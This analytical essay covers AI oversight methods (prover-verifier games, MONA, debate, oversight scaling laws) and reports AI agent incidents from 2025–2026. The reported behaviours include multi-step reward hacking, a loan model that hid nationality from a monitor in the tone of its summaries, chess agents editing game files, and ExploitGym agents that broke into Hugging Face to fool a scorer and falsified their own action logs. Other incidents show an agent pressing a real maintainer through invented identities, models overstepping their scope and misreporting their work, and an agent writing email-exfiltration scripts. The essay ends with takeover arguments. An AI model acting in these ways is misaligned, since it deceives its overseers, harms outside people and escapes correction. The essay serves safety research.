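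They suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could explain the solution. Kim and Lee (2026) develop this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver only to be correct, then train a "translator" to rewrite its solution so that a weaker model can check it, while keeping the solver's answer. This should avoid the tax, because the solver never has to write for a reader. A sound proof is enough to check the answer to a mathematics problem, however the solver found it, but an overseer checking a plan may also need to know why the solver chose it. The translation would then have to be faithful to the solver's reasons as well as easy to check.

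### Approving one step at a time

The prover-verifier game is meant to help overseers understand more of what a system does. Farquhar and colleagues instead try to keep the system to plans its overseers already understand, using a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action *a* in state $s_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i, a) + E\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

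where the sum adds up later rewards, which the factor γ may discount. If a strange first step leads to a large reward ten steps later, training strengthens the first step, whether or not anybody understands the connection. MONA removes the sum and replaces it with a person's or a model's judgement:

$$r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent proposes an action, the overseer scores it without seeing what it leads to, and training adjusts the action using only that step's total. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look worthwhile to the overseer. If the overseer can't understand a plan, its early steps get no reward for the plan's later success.

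Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps together earn reward for something the developers would not want. In their first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A grader rewarded correct test cases, regardless of how much of the task they covered.

In an invented example, the grader gives thorough tests and trivial tests 0.9 each, and the model's code would later earn 0.5 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training compares the totals, 1.4 and 1.9, and so favours trivial tests. MONA compares only the grader's scores, which are equal, so it does not favour trivial tests even if the grader fails to notice that they are trivial.

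The experiment's results largely matched this. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests and poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

In the second test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. Its summary of a Welsh applicant's finances was favourable, but when the researchers changed only her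 nationality to English, the new summary described the same income as leaving her very little to spare. Each summary reads like an ordinary assessment, so a person would probably have to compare them to notice the code. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions.

The third test was a small grid world where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for twice the reward. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. With less accurate approval scores, the MONA agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but the researchers still found a planning distance at which it did well without cheating.

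The approval has to come from a prediction, because the hack returns if approval depends on the outcome. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and scored the summary by how good the copy's decision was. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries.

MONA discards good unhuman plans along with bad ones if the overseer cannot see their value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which they say would be "difficult, if not impossible" to learn with MONA because it relied on foresight that surprised people. An overseer who thought the move was a mistake would have given it a low score, and the eventual win could not have corrected that score. An agent trained with MONA could still outperform people by proposing plans they would not have thought of but can recognise as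 good.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, which they thought could do only limited harm. MONA also leaves single-step hacks in place, such as code that stores the expected answers to the tests, and the agent may still benefit from misleading the overseer about the current step. It does not remove a model's existing inclination to cheat. These experiments used short or very simple tasks, so they show that the method can work but not how much performance a capable agent would lose.

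### Judges weaker than the systems they judge

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. In one such method, debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) explain in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the theory behind debate guarantees accurate supervision only after the debaters have finished training on the judge's verdicts. Their experiments used models that had not been trained this way.

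Studies of debate with human judges have had mixed results. Kirchner and colleagues cite one in which debate did not help people with limited time, and two in which it did. In one of those two, people judged better after a debate than after consultancy, where a single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

Engels and three colleagues measured how oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games, with one side as the overseer and the other trying to defeat oversight. They rated players on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated *d* points below an opponent wins with probability

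$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,d/400}}$$

A player rated 200 points below an opponent wins about 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins about 9%. Each model had one rating for overseeing and another for evading oversight. The researchers fitted lines relating these ratings to the model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the stronger system was 400 points ahead in general ability.

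| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so the figure for debate is less impressive than its large lead over the others suggests. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens.

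They also assume that developers bridge the gap in the best number of stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with an 80% chance each give a 51% chance overall. When the overseer was at a large disadvantage in the game, a single stage was best.

In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters did not mislead them more often. In Backdoor Code, ability helped attackers more than overseers, mostly because stronger attackers more often wrote a working backdoor. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers. Even the strongest attackers did not succeed much more than half the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10% estimate looks pessimistic compared with results from the games the models actually played.

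All the overseers were language models, and the researchers told the systems being overseen to misbehave. The backdoors were often obvious to people. The games also measured differences in skill rather than in how unhuman the methods were. A model that wins at Mafia uses familiar kinds of lies, so overseers can lose to a stronger system that uses human methods. An unhuman method would add to the overseers' disadvantage.

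More recent work examines whether a weak judge's verdicts are good enough to train on. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy and with judging the answer alone and, as its title indicates, favours debate. A September survey, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), however, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and considers it too early to rank oversight methods for agents in real use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), from October, found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. It also identified no research on how people could keep up with large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated research.

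### Whether judging is easier than producing

Yudkowsky thinks this kind of oversight fails where people would need it most. In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, he argues that a powerful AI would be useful because it knew things about the world that we do not. Its plans would rest on those facts, so people could not work out what the plans would do. He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the full design of an air conditioner. They would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they have never heard of.

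Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He writes that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also doubts that AI systems will necessarily know very different things from us, since they may build most of their scientific knowledge by explicit reasoning and experiment, much as human scientists do. Jan Leike, who worked on the prover-verifier games, agrees that checking is easier, and in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* he extends the principle to alignment research.

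The experiments partly support Christiano. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power learned to check the prover's solutions. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found far more flaws in summaries when a model pointed some out, and that increasing model size improved critiques more than summaries. MONA also depends on checking work being easier than producing it, since an overseer who could approve only plans they might have made themselves would limit the agent to their own level.

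But none of these experiments tested Yudkowsky's case. The judges already knew the facts of grade-school mathematics, and the researchers needed known answers to train the verifier. Many debate studies do withhold facts from the judge, usually by letting only the debaters read a story. A debater in those studies can settle a point by quoting the story, but there is no source to quote for an undiscovered law of physics.

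The air conditioner also shows why results are easier to check than plans. The thirteenth-century observer could switch it on and feel the cold air. A teacher could also explain the design, starting with a demonstration that a gas cools as it expands. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when nobody can safely try the plan first and the system cannot or will not teach the missing facts. Christiano's claim is more convincing in much of research and development, where people can run small trials.

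Even where judging work is easier than producing it, a judge may accept some bad work, and training can lead a model to produce more of it. In one of Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier and was not told to be helpful or sneaky. They trained it until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. The prover did not need to want to deceive the verifier, because training reinforced any wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

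A hypothetical calculation shows how the difficulty of checking combines with a system's goals. Suppose overseers wrongly approve 1% of flawed plans of a familiar kind and 10% of flawed plans that use unhuman methods. One system shares its overseers' goals, but 1 in 50 of its plans is flawed by accident. Another system has a different goal and can predict the overseers' verdicts. It considers 20 flawed plans that would serve its own goal, looking for one they will approve.

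| | Familiar plans | Unhuman plans |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goal: chance that a plan is flawed and passes | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Wrong goal: chance that at least one of 20 flawed plans passes | 18% | 88% |

Hard-to-check methods weaken oversight in both rows. When the goal is shared, overseers miss ten times as many honest mistakes, which may be tolerable if people can repair the damage. When the goal is wrong, the system can choose the plans that its overseers misjudge, and there are more such plans when they do not understand its methods.

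## Incidents with deployed and tested agents in 2025 and 2026

In the oversight experiments, researchers set the task and knew in advance what would count as cheating, but investigators of a real incident have to work out from the logs what the agents were trying to do. In most of the cases made public so far, they have concluded that the agents had an aim anyone would recognise. How reliable those conclusions are depends on what the investigators could see and who read the logs.

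### Winning at chess without playing

In 2025, Palisade Research told language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish, which was far too strong for them. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models including o1-preview, o3 and DeepSeek's R1 often edited the game's files instead of losing. Models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4o, tried this only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

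The method was hardly unhuman, since people also cheat by moving pieces when their opponent looks away. The researchers had set the goal. The models lacked one of the limits on how to pursue a goal that people leave unstated, because people take "win" to mean "win by playing".

The conclusion about the goal is fairly strong, because the instructions stated the goal and the tampering served it. It is less clear why reasoning models cheat more readily. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds similar behaviour in models from all the leading companies, and more of it after reinforcement learning on reasoning and when models reason for longer. Without access to the companies' training, the study could not determine whether the models were repeating tricks that had earned reward or whether their style of reasoning leads to tricks. In most of the tests at least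 one model rarely cheated, so cheating is not inevitable in a capable model.

### The message board

The largest incident began in July 2026 with a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to obtain a secret string, called the flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a program, and the instructions prohibited any other method. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to work in isolation, and gave some of them enough budget to run for days.

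Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's technical report on the incident finds that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task asked for ideas in an internal service that other agents also used. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages there. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI agents, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into part of its production systems.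 About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Much of what the agents did resembles office life. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed on ways to pause or veto risky actions, set up personal mailboxes, and began signing messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Hundreds of agents built all this in about four days. At the height of the attack, over 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined in.

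The agents' readiness to sacrifice themselves was stranger. To learn how the test worked, the group needed experiments that could ruin a participating agent's task or end its run, and that agent would often never see the result. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another still had a very large budget and hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." People sometimes give up their lives for comrades, but seldom to help strangers they met that week cheat in an exam.

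The incident was also hard to reconstruct, mainly because there was so much to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The messages were in a shorthand that made little sense out of context, but people could usually follow a single message once they knew its background.

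### What the agents were after

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They carried on because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They wanted to know how this scorer worked so that they could fool it, and hoped Hugging Face held records of earlier tests.

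As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI did not check transcripts in the way the agents feared, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had. An observer who knew the real scoring rule but not the agents' mistake might have concluded that they liked breaking into systems, since they kept doing it after they had the answers. This fits Dennett's warning that an observer who is wrong about what information a machine has will misread its behaviour.

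Accounts of the motive differ. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report in August also describes them as trying to find solutions online. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, who call the limits of the investigation "terrifying", likewise describe an attack to obtain the answers. Wijk and colleagues think that information about the scorer mattered more, partly because many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. They had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

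| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons. When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or records for about 30%.

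The dispute is over an instrumental goal. Stealing an answer and fooling a scorer are both ways to pass, so both accounts are consistent with an agent pursuing grades, which reinforcement learning could plausibly teach it to do. But an agent that cared only about its own grade would not have volunteered to fail. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and its review found that agents had sometimes improvised their own channels during training and been rewarded for it. Helping other agents may have become a habit that no longer depended on reward, much as collecting keys did for the agent in the maze. The volunteers may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

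The attack fits the pursuit of grades only loosely. Wijk and colleagues report that agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, and were broadly hoping to find something interesting. OpenAI found that the internal model had probed its surroundings more and more during part of its training, and that this was sometimes rewarded. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program from its outputs got hold of the original, copied it and received the reward. Training of this kind could make a model inclined to seek access, and the scorer then gave it a reason to do so.

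A rerun in a sealed environment could help separate these motives. Researchers would convince the agents that any correct flag counted, however they obtained it. An agent that wanted only to pass would submit its flag and stop. If it kept seeking access or helping others, it would have some further motive. In a related test, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when models ran with the instructions and software that its customers' models use. That counts against a drive to break in wherever possible, although models may also behave better when a task looks like real use.

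The agents knew of the limits they crossed. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it would mean manipulating a real person. No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered doing so.

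The broad conclusion that most of the agents were trying to beat the test seems well supported, but the split between 60% and 30% is much less secure. The conclusion rests on the agents' messages and assignments, which concentrated on the scorer, as well as on their private reasoning. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, which makes that reasoning somewhat more credible. However, the model that labelled the motives had itself taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its labels in detail. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied.

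### Pressure on a real person

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller case in its own tests the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 across 9 of its 43 runs.

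In the worst of these, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI had seen no clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

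The agent used a method familiar to human confidence tricksters. AISI concludes that the agent was trying to complete its task, and cites the difficulty of the challenge and a faulty prompt that led agents in some runs to think there was no permitted solution. That cannot be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs had what they needed and still overstepped.

AISI does not know when, or whether, the agent understood that it was dealing with a real person. If it thought the maintainer was part of an exercise, its lies were closer to bluffing in a game, but if it knew the maintainer was real, it put solving the challenge ahead of honesty. Its actions would look the same in both cases, so knowing that it aimed to solve the challenge does not tell us what it would be willing to do to people to achieve that.

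Nobody had told these agents to avoid manipulating people. AISI later ran simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra that sometimes gave such instructions explicitly. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed a similar unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests it continued after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had expressly forbidden it. Astra may have suspected that the targets were simulated, in which case the results are weaker evidence of how it would act towards real ones.

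### A model that did too much

On 28 September 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a model that sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Human workers also do these things, so none of this behaviour is unhuman.

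OpenAI has not attributed a motive to the model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it had improved on "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, and that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the company still planned to investigate the cause. Rewarding finished work may reinforce any behavior that helps finish it, including not stopping to ask. That would explain the overreach but not the inaccurate reports, which perhaps arose because graders had rewarded reports that sounded good. The public evidence consists of a few remarks to the press, so any conclusion about this model's goals is weak.

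Whether a model is found to overstep can depend on the test. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in OpenAI's evaluations, the earlier Astra was more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope. Astra had a much worse record than Sol in AISI's simulations, which were run without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

### Told never to give up

In October, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents an impossible task. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of a report by the news site BleepingComputer, says that the agents had to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. Their instructions repeatedly told them never to stop. On 20 October about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark the problems supposedly came from. Some posed as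 Epoch AI staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed the substitution and went back to the real site.

Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. If the account is accurate, the agents were prompted to persist, so no hidden drive is needed to explain why they did. As in the chess study, the question is why their persistence came with so few limits.

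### The cases nobody hears about

These incidents are a small and unrepresentative sample. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, few of which have become public. The attack on Hugging Face came to light because it damaged another company, and AISI's case because unusual traffic set off an alarm. Less disruptive conduct is easier to miss, so an agent whose odd goal disturbed nobody would be less likely to appear in any report. OpenAI's agents had already built a message board in May, and one of the company's teams noticed some of the activity, but the staff who handle incidents did not grasp its importance until after the attack.

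The agents' own reasoning is also selective. Investigators can read it only where a company shares it, and agents write it in words learned from people, so a drive with no ordinary name would probably appear there as something familiar, such as curiosity. Investigators' labels have the same limitation. Every reason in the table of motives is one a person might give, and a stranger one would have ended up under the nearest heading, perhaps among the 44 cases of opportunistic exploration. "Understanding the scorer" may therefore accurately describe only the part of the motive that people can put into words.

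One incident is hard to describe even in this way. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, after its context was reset, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI says it is uncertain of the cause but suspects a side effect of training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an agent will read. If that training showed the model many such attacks, the agent may have reproduced one without having any use for the email, though an investigator choosing from a list of motives would probably have chosen data theft.

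## Which kind of strangeness matters for risk

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to beat a test, and they organised themselves much as people would. A system can evidently do harm without having very strange methods or goals. Writers who expect far worse harm from future systems disagree about what strangeness would add to the risk.

### The argument that everyone dies

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Carlsmith sets out its central argument roughly as follows:

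1. Current techniques produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to well-rewarded behaviour in training.
2. What such an AI most wants is a world that people would find worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and reshape it to suit those drives.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques like today's, it will make the world worthless to us.

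In the argument for AI takeover, humans lose because the system has unhuman goals, and they could not foresee how because its methods are unhuman too. Predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it is called Vingean uncertainty, and it usually depends on knowing the system's goal. Here nobody knows the goal, so the argument relies on convergent instrumental reasons instead. Because resources are useful for many different goals, an observer could predict a takeover without knowing what the system wanted them for.

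The third premise does not strictly depend on unhuman methods. A system that planned as people do, but much faster and in a million copies, might also win. Strange methods would make defence harder, because people prepare for the attacks they can imagine.

The second premise rests on an older idea, the fragility of value. Suppose a goal captures everything people care about except variety. A system that pursued this goal mildly might do a lot of good, but one that pursued it as hard as possible might find the best hour anyone could live and repeat it forever. Small errors in a goal matter more as the system optimises harder, because the world that best satisfies a slightly wrong goal may be terrible by the standards people actually hold.

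Carlsmith accepts this for systems that care about long-term outcomes and optimise for them extremely hard. But he points out that the argument applies to any motives that are not exactly right, whether or not they are alien. The usual theoretical reasons for thinking that value is fragile would also apply to slight psychological differences between people. If those reasons are sound, an ordinary human with unlimited power to remake the universe would be dangerous too, and much of the danger comes from the extreme optimisation.

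### How much ambition a takeover needs

A tangle of drives might include nothing that calls for ruling the world. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that with so many preferences, at least one is likely to be open-ended, so that a little more matter and energy would always satisfy it slightly better. An invented calculation shows the appeal of this. If a system has 50 independent drives and each has a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is

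$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

With a single drive it would be 5%. Carlsmith thinks the book gives no strong argument that AIs will have many drives. A system that cared only about some odd version of reward would also be alien, but it would have just one drive.

His other objection is more important. An open-ended drive gives a system some reason to seize power, but the system may have stronger reasons not to. He lists how content it is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to the acts a takeover would involve, how much it dislikes the results of failure, and how much it wants the power. These can be combined in a simplified formula. The system attempts a takeover if

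$$pA - (1-p)F - I > S$$

where *p* is its chance of success, *A* the value it places on the power, *F* the cost of failing, *I* its aversion to the acts themselves and *S* the value of its best permitted option. Let *A* be 10, *F* 8, *I* 2 and *S* 1. With a 30% chance of success, the left side is −4.6 and the system behaves. With a 99% chance, the left side is about 7.8 and it attempts the takeover, though its motives are exactly the same.

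When an AI system is nearly certain to succeed in taking power, fear of failure no longer deters it. If it also has many routes to power, it can pick one it has no aversion to, and then even a slight wish for power may be enough to make it try. Yudkowsky and Soares have this situation in mind, and their conclusion is hard to reject in that case. The argument is much weaker for systems of intermediate ability, which could not easily succeed. Carlsmith cares most about those systems because he hopes people can use them to make their successors safe.

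### Rejecting power for strange reasons

Yudkowsky distinguishes a sovereign AI, whose values are so good that people could let it shape the future without ever correcting it, from a corrigible one, which accepts correction although its values are imperfect. A sovereign AI would take over the world too. It would merely do good things afterwards. Carlsmith wants corrigible systems instead, and argues that strangeness matters less for them:

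1. A useful AI has to follow instructions and reject "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.
2. To reject such an option, it has to recognise the action as one of the kind it rejects, much as an image classifier recognises a cat.
3. Image classifiers work in unhuman ways but still get most new photographs right.
4. So an AI with strange motives could still reject the rogue options that it actually meets.

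The second step depends on motives that apply to actions rather than outcomes. A person who refuses to lie may refuse even when one lie now would save them from telling five later. Carlsmith thinks an AI could treat instructions in the same way. If told to make money over the next ten years, it would plan for the long term because the instruction requires it, not because it wanted the money. If it were also told to obey the law and allow people to shut it down, it would follow those instructions too.

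He imagines two AIs that refuse to lie. The first is motivated by honesty and the second by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training and testing but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is safe if the two concepts also match in the dangerous situations it meets in practice. People already rely on one another in this way. Two friends may disagree about whether some far-fetched act would be dishonest and still trust each other with money.

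The household robot with an odd category for dogs would have passed this test most of the time. Carlsmith compares recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs with producing the most catlike image possible. He expects small errors in the concept of a cat to matter more in the second task, which involves searching for whatever scores highest. On his view, a corrigible AI uses its concept of rogue behaviour to filter its options, not to search for the least rogue action imaginable. He admits that this is partly an intuition, but he has seen no argument that corrigibility is fragile in the way value may be.

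The comparison is weakest where an AI has a long-term goal as well as a set of prohibitions. Nobody takes photographs of cats in order to get them past the classifier, whereas a planner looks for actions that serve its goal and that its prohibitions do not cover. Forbid lying, and it may find a way to mislead people with true statements. Writers on alignment call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour, and Carlsmith regards it as one of the two biggest difficulties for corrigibility. Suppose that an AI has 100 independent routes to power and its prohibitions have a 99% chance of covering each one. The chance that they cover every route is

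$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

With only three routes, it is 97%. This is a good reason to limit what a system can do as well as which goals it has, and Carlsmith's plan relies on both.

The other big difficulty is deciding how much weight to give the prohibitions. If an aversion to lying is too weak, a large enough gain will outweigh it, but if it is absolute, the system may become so focused on avoiding the slightest risk of saying something false that it is useless.

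Both difficulties would remain if the AI had perfectly human scruples. It could still look for a lawful and honest way to take over. Strangeness also makes it harder for developers to guess where the gaps are, because an unhuman concept of honesty may have gaps where a person wouldn't look.

### From safe situations to dangerous ones

In the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that today's AIs, like the image classifier, behave weirdly only in extreme cases. They argue that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training, simply because it would be more intelligent and have more options. They give two examples from human history. The desire for sex served reproduction quite well until people invented condoms, and nobody could easily have predicted ice cream from what our ancestors ate. In both cases, new technology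 revealed differences between what evolution selected for and what people want.

Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable. Developers could increase a system's abilities only where it has no rogue options, test it at its new level, and only then give it riskier work. They could also keep training it on the tasks it actually does. If they checked a random sample of its work, and the system could not distinguish the sampled pieces from the rest, the dangerous situations would look just like the ones it was trained on.

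This answer works only if people can judge the work they sample, and OpenAI's mathematics experiment showed how training for correct answers can make that harder. A developer who rewards plans without understanding them may teach the system to reject only the rogue options that people can recognise. Unhuman methods therefore threaten Carlsmith's plan even if the system begins with no unhuman goal. The attack on Hugging Face showed that keeping dangerous options out of reach is also difficult.

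Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make it harder to predict how a system will generalise, and that a system that could destroy the world has to meet a far higher standard than a cat classifier. He also grants that the classifier comparison doesn't address scheming, because a classifier does not do well in tests in order to mislead its testers. He calls reliance on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives "extremely dangerous", and mainly hopes that less capable AIs will help people find a way to avoid such reliance.

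### Whether misbehaviour so far looks alien

By November 2025, when Carlsmith was writing, researchers had seen models deceive people, try to copy themselves elsewhere and resist shutdown. Carlsmith observed that the models mostly did so for reasons people could understand. They were trying to be helpful, avoid harm, play a human-like persona or finish a task, or perhaps they had come to value survival or power for its own sake. He knew of no model that had reasoned, when it thought nobody was watching, that the world it most wanted was worthless to humans and that it should scheme to bring that world about.

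The incidents of 2026 do not clearly include such a case either, although investigators' labels and gaps in the models' written reasoning could have hidden one. The lack of openly alien reasoning is some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's first premise, but the incomplete record weakens it.

Carlsmith also complains that people who worry about alignment often count only the failures. Many of them took the erratic behaviour of Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, as a warning in 2023. If that was evidence that alignment is hard, the rarity of similar episodes since should be evidence that it is easier. This seems right, but developers repair the failures they see, so good behaviour in ordinary conversation is weaker evidence about the unfamiliar situations that the argument concerns.

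### Ruthlessness from searching for what works

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical AI modelled on the human brain, defends a closer connection between methods and motives. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues roughly as follows:

1. An AI that can found companies or invent new sciences is not acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the actions that work.
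2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either it searches for actions that lead to outcomes it wants, or it imitates people who already know what to do.
3. Imitation cannot take it far beyond what people already know.
4. A search uses any means that raise its score, unless something in the objective counts against them.
5. So an AI that goes far beyond people will be ruthless by default.

Even an objective that sounds harmless can lead to ruthless behavior. If the objective is to make the human happy, a powerful search may settle on drugging the human. If lying is penalized only when somebody notices, the system learns that it is bad to be caught lying. Byrnes attributes this ruthlessness to the same process that makes reinforcement learning and planning so effective. We still can't infer AlphaGo's goals from Move 37, but a search strong enough to find such moves in the real world would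 also find brutal ones, and the system would need a reason not to use them.

Humans are the obvious counterexample, since Byrnes thinks our brains also work by reinforcement learning and planning. He replies that evolution gave us social instincts that restrain us, and that nobody yet knows how to write their equivalent for a machine, though he hopes somebody will find out. In *Foom & Doom 2* he describes the technical problem as much harder than most language model researchers think, but probably less intractable than Yudkowsky thinks.

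Byrnes argues that language models are a partial exception because they get most of their abilities by imitating people, who are not usually ruthless. He doubts that this exception would last in an AI that makes discoveries on its own for a long time. If millions of language models were sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep in order to build new sciences. Byrnes thinks that only a test of what works could keep this process from going wrong, and that centuries of such learning would dilute whatever the models had learned from people. He believes that language models cannot do this at all, so he expects the danger to come from a different kind of AI.

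The most substantial objection came from a commenter on the essay, who proposed that developers keep training the model's character throughout training. The model could also judge new lessons by its existing values, as people do. The commenter thought measures like these were more than 50% likely to keep AIs nice.

A simple model helps to locate the disagreement. Let $x_n$ be the share of a system's behaviour that comes from its good character after *n* rounds of learning. Each round replaces a fraction *d* of the old influences, and a fraction *c* of the new material is character training:

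$$x_{n+1} = (1-d)\,x_n + d\,c$$

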